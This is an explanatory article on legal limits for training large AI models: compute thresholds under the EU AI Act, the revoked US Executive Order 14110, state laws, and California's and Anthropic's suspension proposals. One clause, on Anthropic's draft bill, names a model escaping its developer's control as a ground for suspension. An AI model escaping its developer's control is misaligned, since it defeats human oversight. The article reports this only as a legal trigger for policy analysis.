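# Legal limits on training ever-larger AI models: reporting duties, suspension powers and proposed caps

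## What a training-compute threshold is and what a law can attach to it

No law known to be in force in early December 2026 forbids a company from training an AI model above a given size or capability. The laws that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them require the developer, alongside the training, to notify an authority, assess and reduce risks, publish a safety plan and report incidents.

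What a law can attach to a training-compute threshold may soon change. In mid-November 2026, the administration of California governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state take the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap how much computing a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin rates this as far stronger than any earlier government proposal, but adds that "None of it is law yet". The legislature returns on 7 December. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* also reports that the recommendations are not binding and that California has no such shutdown power today. At the federal level, the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) found in October that the United States still had no single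 comprehensive law on developing or deploying AI.

A training-compute threshold is a number of operations set in a legal text. A rule applies to the developer of any model whose training took more computation than that number, and other criteria may bring in models below it. President Biden issued the first such threshold in October 2023, in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and the European Union adopted its own in 2024. The two numbers that recur are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the United States. The threshold determines only whom a rule covers. The legislature decides separately what covered developers must do or may not do.

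### Counting operations

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers call this long initial stage pretraining. Later stages adjust the same parameters further, for instance through fine-tuning on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behavior more likely.

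Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster of chips works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a US law journal article, likens the FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size takes about nine and a half months to reach the same total. A threshold in FLOP treats the two training runs alike, but a threshold in FLOP/s would apply to the large cluster and perhaps not to the small one, whatever either was computing.

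For a standard dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple estimate of the total is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two passes through the model. Running a token forward costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Running the error backward, to work out how each parameter should change, costs about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, in its largest version, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

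6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold.

Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so the estimate should use the number of parameters active per token, which can be far smaller than the advertised total. The formula also covers only pretraining. Correct figures for the same model can differ because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, there is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Published estimates usually stop at the final pretraining run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

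### Why lawmakers chose this number

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before a model exists, when nobody can test the model's abilities. A developer has to decide on the number of parameters and training tokens before it books the chips, so it can calculate the total compute and notify an authority in advance. The count is also reasonably objective, and an inspector could check it afterwards.

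Training at this scale requires specialised chips and at least millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without the law having to exempt them by name.

Training compute is linked to capability, but only loosely. More compute lowers a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) smoothly and fairly predictably, but practical abilities improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic during the development of GPT-3, where the early models scored close to zero and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training run also doesn't always produce the best model. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude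 Opus 4.

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them against the criticism that they will soon be obsolete, but the defence depends on what the threshold is used for. The law journal article likewise proposes a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the number. It is much harder to say whether the same number could serve as the basis for an outright prohibition.

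### Where known models fall

Most commercial developers keep their figures secret, so *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) relied on outside estimates for the best-known systems: 2.2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. The research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of models, also puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model estimated to have passed 10^26. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), from the same month, states that no known model had yet done so.

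No estimate of training compute with a stated method seems to be public for the closed frontier models of 2026. The headlines of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November cover chip shipments, inference capacity and test scores, and none gives a training total for such a model. Instead, there are two claims from a political argument, made within a week of each other. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that threshold about a hundred times below the leading models, which implies a figure near 10^27 for those models. The article gives no basis for the comparison.

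By contrast, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these include models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to be above 10^26 FLOP.

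McCandlish's statement deserves more weight than the 10^27 figure because he has access to the numbers. It is still an unaudited company claim, and it gives no total for any single model. McCandlish argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25, which would bring more of Anthropic's models under the American rules. That makes it less likely that he was trying to make the company appear too small for them.

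His statement also bears on forecasts of how many models each threshold will catch. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). It counts each new training run once, however many variants the developer later derives from it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different model and projected 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, where steady growth along Epoch's path would give about 120. It projected 165 above 10^25 by the same date, up from the 24 Epoch counted at the end of 2024. Both forecasts assume that the biggest training runs keep growing at about the same pace as before. If other developers have saved compute as Anthropic says it has, the 10^26 counts will probably be too high, though Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

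### From the number to a legal consequence

The consequences that a law can attach to a threshold run from nothing at all to a flat prohibition.

| Consequence | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|
| Definition only | The law names a class of models, and membership alone brings no duty. |
| Reporting duty | The developer must tell an authority or the public about the model, and may train it regardless. |
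| Duty to assess and reduce risk | The developer must test for dangers and act on the results, but needs nobody's permission. |
| Prior approval | The developer may not begin until an authority has said yes. |
| Suspension power | An authority may halt a particular model's development, release or use after making a finding about it. |
| Training cap | Nobody may carry out a training run above a stated amount of compute. |

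The consequences in the table, down to the duty to assess, leave the decision to train with the company. The three US states with frontier-model laws, California, New York and Illinois, chose from these consequences. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their statutes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law leaves even the design of the safety practices to the companies and requires them to disclose the evidence. The title of GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach.

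The order in the table is only a rough guide to severity, since a great deal depends on the drafting. Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 both contain a suspension power, but they differ on whether officials need a court's approval first. Under a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before a model could be suspended, and no other agency could suspend one. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* gives the test as an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Under the California recommendations, officials could issue the order themselves on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe.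 It would take effect at once, and the developer would have to go to court to get it lifted.

A prior-approval requirement can also amount to a training cap if the licensing authority never grants a licence, and a cap with a procedure for exemptions works much like a licensing requirement.

A law can combine compute with other tests of who is covered. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which its draft bill builds on, would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

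### Training, deployment and internal use

A law can apply when a developer trains a model, uses it internally, or deploys it by making it available to others. Before deployment, the developer may use the model inside the company, often for months, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model. Anthropic's draft bill lists development, deployment and internal use separately. If a law regulates only deployment, a company can train a model of any size and use it for its own research without triggering the law.

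The distinction also separates proposals that sound alike. California's suggested limit on computing for AI-run research restricts what a company does with models it already has, so it is a cap on compute but not a training cap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a developer would have to keep each newly trained model out of capability-raising research for the first 14 days, with safety work exempt. A company could obey both rules and still train a model ten times larger than its last.

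### Compute triggers and capability triggers

A law can also base its consequences on what a model can do, rather than on the compute used to train it. For example, the trigger could be that a model can give real help with a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack unaided. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is an even less direct one, so compute should decide which models get a closer look but should not settle high-stakes questions by itself. Amodei describes two possible legal limits on the most powerful models. One would limit the compute that companies use to raise capability, and the other would limit training or deploying models beyond a set capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second, with the regulator setting the levels.

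The drawback of a capability trigger is that it requires a model to test. By then part of the training, possibly all of it, has already happened, so the rule can stop a developer from continuing training or releasing the model but cannot easily stop it from starting. Testing at intervals during a training run helps if the tests detect the capability in question.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss as a measure partway between the two. Each company would commit not to train a model below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a matching milestone. Loss is a better indicator of what the finished model can do than a count of operations, and a developer can measure it during training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by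 publishing the company's loss curve, and cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate loss differently, so a law that set a loss limit would first have to specify how to compute it.

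## The European Union: duties above 10^25 operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a company that plans to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP for the EU market must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. It does not need the Commission's permission to start, and no article forbids a training run because of its size. Some provisions come closer to a power to stop training, but whether they amount to one depends on their exact wording.

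### How a model enters the category

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 51 (the European Commission's online consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026), a model enters the category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that.

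Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This shifts the burden of proof from the Commission to the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market), which has to show that the model is not dangerous or especially capable.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains that "high-impact capabilities", the test behind the presumption, has no fixed level, and that it expects the required level to rise as models improve. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

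### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement, or of it becoming known that it will. The guidelines ask providers to estimate the total compute before the large pretraining run begins and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25 operations. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking compute use for as long as the model exists, because later training can push the total above the threshold.

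The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and how the provider arrived at it. Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for a reply, and the provider could lawfully begin the run on the day it sends the notification.

The Commission largely has to trust the figure that providers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking reported compute or whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs. The law still gives providers a reason to report. If the Commission learns of a model that a provider should have notified it about, it can put the model in the category itself and fine the provider.

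A provider that thinks its model doesn't belong in the category can attach its arguments to the notification. The obvious argument is that the model is not, or will not be, among the most advanced. Since the model may not exist yet, the provider can offer forecasts, such as benchmark results extrapolated from smaller models. The European Commission says the arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. It will consider how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 operations and anything else that affects the model's abilities. Safeguards don't count as an argument, because the model still poses the risk they are meant to contain.

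The provider must meet its duties while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model met the condition.

Because the definition is relative to the most advanced models, the presumption should become easier to rebut for models just above the threshold as those models improve. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so its provider could reasonably argue that it does not match the most advanced models. That argument would fail if efficient training let the model match them anyway.

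### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute (or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", so a model with modest capabilities could qualify through its effect on the market.

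A designated provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

Designation makes the 10^25 threshold hard to evade, at least in theory, because a developer that stays just below it can still face the same duties. The Commission can use designation only to impose those duties, not to prohibit a model.

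### The 2025 guidelines: 10^23, cumulative compute and the one-third rule

The guidelines set out the interpretation of the Act on which the Commission bases its enforcement. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission also has a second, lower threshold. Its indicative test for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language (as text or speech), images from text or video from text. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model of one billion parameters on a lot of data. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1 received.

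The numerical test has exceptions in both directions. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech, which passes the test but isn't general-purpose. A weather model or a chess program of that size is also outside the definition. Since the 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models, a company could train a weather model with 10^26 FLOP without having to give notification under these provisions.

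The Act counts training compute cumulatively, and the guidelines define a single model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A provider therefore can't split 2 × 10^25 FLOP between two training stages and present the results as two smaller models. The provider may estimate the total from the hardware (how many chips ran, for how long and how fast) or from the model's architecture and data, as the six-operations formula does.

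A company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission chose a relative measure because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the limit.

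Oddly, under the indicative criterion, a company could modify a very large model using more compute than the Act's threshold for systemic risk and still not become the provider of the result. A third of Llama 3.1's training compute is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model and stay below the criterion.

### The duties above the threshold

Two layers of duties apply to a systemic-risk model. The first, in Article 53, applies to all general-purpose models and requires technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties, unless they are systemic-risk models.

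Article 55 adds four safety duties. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from the model's development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the other two duties, which are to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

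| Duty | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | No. The provider may train without waiting for an answer. |
| Keep technical documentation | No. It records how the provider trained and tested the model. |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No. |
| Follow a copyright policy | No, although it can take protected works out of the training data. |
| Publish a summary of training content | No. |
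| Evaluate the model | Not by itself. Bad results can give the provider a reason to stop. |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Only if nothing short of stopping would reduce the risk adequately. |
| Report serious incidents | No. The report follows the incident, with possible corrective measures. |
| Maintain cybersecurity | Not by its terms, but a provider may have to delay a run to secure the data centre. |

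Of these duties, only the duty to mitigate could plausibly limit a training run. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to carry it out continuously from the start of pretraining, so a provider that finds a grave danger halfway through a run cannot wait until release to address it. However, Article 55 does not name stopping as a mitigation or set a level of risk at which a provider has to stop. The provider makes the first judgment, and the Commission can dispute it later.

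### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

If the Commission does dispute it, its strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can do this without first persuading a court, unlike the government under the federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Washington.

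The grounds for using the power are broad, since the clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that a measure be necessary and appropriate, with no separate threshold of harm. The power's scope is narrower, because all three measures concern the supply of a model to others. A provider that withdraws a model from the EU market has complied, even if it continues to train the same model in the United States. Losing European revenue might persuade it to stop, but the order itself would not apply to the training run.

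Another, less clear clause of Article 93 lets the Commission request "mitigation measures" where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk at Union level. The Act doesn't list which measures qualify. The Commission could argue that they include a pause in further training, particularly for a model already on the market that the provider is still improving. The provider would answer that the legislature named restriction, withdrawal and recall where it wanted drastic remedies, and did not name a halt to training. The provider's argument seems stronger, because such a general phrase is a weak basis for a power to interrupt a company's research.

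Timing also limits this clause, because the evaluation comes first. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints, conducts the evaluation with access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The model must therefore be developed enough to evaluate.

The Commission can also take a milder approach, beginning with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A provider could in theory offer to pause training, and the Commission could then make that pause binding.

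### Development before release

The Act's exclusion of research and development weighs against reading it to let the Commission stop a first training run. Under Article 2(8), in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model until the developer releases it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25, part of the reasoning that precedes the articles, confirms that the first exclusion covers product-oriented work as well as pure science.

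Read literally, that seems to exclude the whole training run from the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But Article 52 requires notification once it becomes known that a model will pass the threshold, Article 55 mentions risks from development, and the guidelines count pretraining as the start of a model's lifecycle. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the law's relevance during development among the points companies found unclear.

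The provisions are most consistent with each other if the duties depend on whether a company intends to release the model in the EU. The European Commission asks providers to notify it of systemic-risk models that they are going to place on the EU market. A company that intends such a release takes on duties that cover the model's entire development, so it would be unwise to wait until release day to start meeting them. A company with no such intention has a good case that the exclusion covers it. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether the Commission could enforce the duties during training against a company that has not yet released the model, or that changes its mind about releasing it.

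A company can also place a model on the market by using it internally, without selling it. According to the guidelines, this happens when the company uses the model for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used internally to answer insurance claims would qualify. It is less clear whether a model that only writes code and runs experiments for its successor would. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal analysis that the Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would require in practice.

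The Act covers companies anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market. A developer that clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU can avoid becoming the model's provider under the Act, so it could train a model of any size elsewhere without taking on a provider's duties.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted in 2025, comes closest to a promise to stop training. It sets out steps that providers can take to show that they meet Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the member states accepted it as adequate for that purpose, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under a measure in its chapter on safety and security, signatories proceed with developing a model, making it available or using it only if they have determined that the systemic risks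 are acceptable.

The word "developing" extends the commitment to the training run, which goes further than Article 93. If a signatory found halfway through pretraining that the risks were unacceptable, the Code would not allow it to carry on as before. But the signatory makes that determination using acceptance criteria it wrote itself, and no official has to agree before training continues. Even a run a hundred times above the threshold can go ahead if the company judges the risks acceptable.

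Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this measure. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign has made no promise about when it would stop, but it still has every duty in the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

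A signatory to the Code that kept training a model after finding its risk unacceptable would lose its easiest way to prove compliance with Article 55, and the Commission could open a case under that article. But the Commission would be enforcing the article's duty to mitigate risks, and it is uncertain how that duty applies during development. The Code is best understood as a way for companies to bind themselves, and its effectiveness depends on how strict they make their criteria.

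### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. It promised that during that first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

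Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and let it respond to the preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

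A provider can be fined for breaking the Act's substantive rules, giving wrong or incomplete information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a request under Article 93. The possibility of a fine makes Article 93 requests enforceable. The recital on enforcement likewise describes requests for measures up to and including recall as a way to enforce the Act's obligations.

The Commission began using its new powers in late August 2026 by sending out requests for information, the mildest of its tools. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model to check compliance, and the Commission can then request measures and impose fines. A company that receives a request for information must answer it truthfully and can train in the meantime.

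### Proposals to raise the threshold to 10^26

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which amends details of a law within limits that the law sets. Under Recital 111, the threshold should change over time and be supplemented by benchmarks of capability. Article 51 contains no formula or timetable for these updates, as Ansari points out.

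Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, with a periodic review. An undated European Commission page describes the threshold as under review, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

Raising the threshold tenfold would cut the number of models covered at the end of 2028 by about half, according to forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. It could also free frontier models from the presumption, including, according to Sam McCandlish, most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

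Those models could still qualify in principle if they matched the capabilities of the best models, because Article 51 classifies a model by its capabilities and uses compute only to create a presumption. But they would no longer trigger notification automatically. For an original model, the guidelines treat the compute threshold as the only requirement that triggers notification until the Commission adopts others, so the Commission would have to set capability benchmarks or designate models one by one. This is a reason to adopt benchmarks before, or together with, any increase in the threshold. A higher training threshold would also not address abilities that a model gains from extra computation while in use, which the Act's threshold does not cover.

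The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, but that changes only who has the duties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would have to amend the Act to turn 10^25 or any other figure into a limit on training.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026 but left the threshold unchanged. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, is mainly a simplification law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* highlights later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, new enforcement powers for the AI Office and two new prohibitions. High-risk systems are a separate category, defined by a system's purpose rather than by training compute. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028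 for the high-risk rules, and 2 December 2026 for the two prohibitions.

The bans, added to the Act's list of forbidden practices in Article 5, cover AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images or similar material of people without their consent. A provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if it is intended for that purpose, or if it foreseeably and reproducibly produces the material and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A user breaks the law only by using a system to generate the material.

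The bans apply regardless of model size. They can cover a small image generator that one person trained on a few chips, but they do not cover a model far above 10^25 FLOP that has effective safeguards. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council state that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images and video. A company may therefore train a model that can produce the forbidden material, provided that it builds in adequate safeguards before release.

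## The US federal government: a reporting rule issued and withdrawn

The United States had a compute threshold before the EU did, but kept it for less than fifteen months. President Biden created it through an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, and President Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office. As of early December 2026, no federal reporting duty has replaced it. In June 2026 the government did force one company to withdraw two models, but it did so under export law, without considering how much compute their training had taken.

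### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, directed the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Commerce was to work out the technical definitions, and until it did, these thresholds applied:

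| Subject of the report | Interim threshold | What the government had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans, security measures, who holds the model's parameters, results of safety tests |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Computing cluster in one data centre | Theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

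The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower because models of DNA and proteins are usually much smaller than language models, and a small one might still help someone design a pathogen. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, by the six-operations formula.

The cluster threshold is a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster sustaining that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters sustain well under their theoretical peak, so an actual run would take longer. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who owned hardware capable of a run of 10^26 operations, whether or not anyone had planned one.

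Companies had to report both planned and ongoing training, so the government could learn of a run before it began. But section 4.2 didn't impose a waiting period, require models to pass a test, or give any official the power to block a run. A company that reported alarming results from its red-team (adversarial) tests complied as fully as one that reported no problems.

Congress had not given the president any power over private training runs, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. A Mercatus Center paper critical of the order describes the Act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. One of these is the power to collect information from companies about the industries on which defence depends. The Act also contains stronger powers, such as making companies fill government orders ahead of private ones. Section 4.2 of the order used the Act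 only to obtain information, which did not allow the government to forbid a training run. For that, it would have needed another legal basis, and probably a new statute.

### The quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent regulation to replace these interim arrangements. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required quarterly reports. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have covered clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second, with their machines networked at 300 gigabits per second or faster. The networking condition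 distinguishes a cluster that can work on one model from a building full of unrelated servers.

Each report would have covered the company's plans for the following six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer, according to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*. WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024) lists the subjects as development activities, cybersecurity measures and the results of red-team tests.

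Because the proposed rule covered training planned for the next six months, the bureau would usually have learned of a large run at least three months before it started, which is earlier than the EU's notification rule requires. The American proposal was less demanding in other respects, since companies would only have had to answer the bureau's questions and would have had no duty to reduce risks.

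### Revocation

The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Another order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The rescission removed one of the proposed rule's two main legal bases, leaving the Defense Production Act.

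Trump did not need a vote in Congress to cancel the executive order, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order by signing another. The EU's threshold is part of a regulation, so it cannot be cancelled this way.

The effect of the reporting duty while it lasted is hard to judge. Grok-3, the first model above the general threshold by Epoch AI's estimates, came out a few weeks after the revocation. xAI probably began training it before 20 January, in which case the duty to report planned and current training would have applied.

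### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

With the federal threshold gone, the states became the main source of rules for large models, and the administration opposed those rules too. In December 2025 Trump signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", an order that Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes as one of several actions meant to speed up AI adoption and reduce regulatory burdens. The order puts no duties on developers but directs the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

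An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court can strike one down, and Congress can displace one by passing a federal law, which is called pre-emption. The White House asked Congress for pre-emption in March 2026, in a legislative framework that also opposed new regulatory bodies, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not passed such a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported on 1 December in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the sponsor of one leading federal bill was rewriting it to pre-empt only less strict state laws.

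### Executive Order 14409: voluntary sharing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, which addresses the security of frontier models. Its third section gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers can also ask whether a model still in development falls within the framework, and can choose the trusted partners together with the government. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

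The order applies to "covered frontier models" and sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Because coverage depends on capability, a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies, and the government cannot answer until it has something to test. A model highly skilled in biology but weak at hacking would not be covered.

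The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The public has had little chance to check for such gaps. The framework was due on 1 August, but on 9 September a coalition was still asking the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

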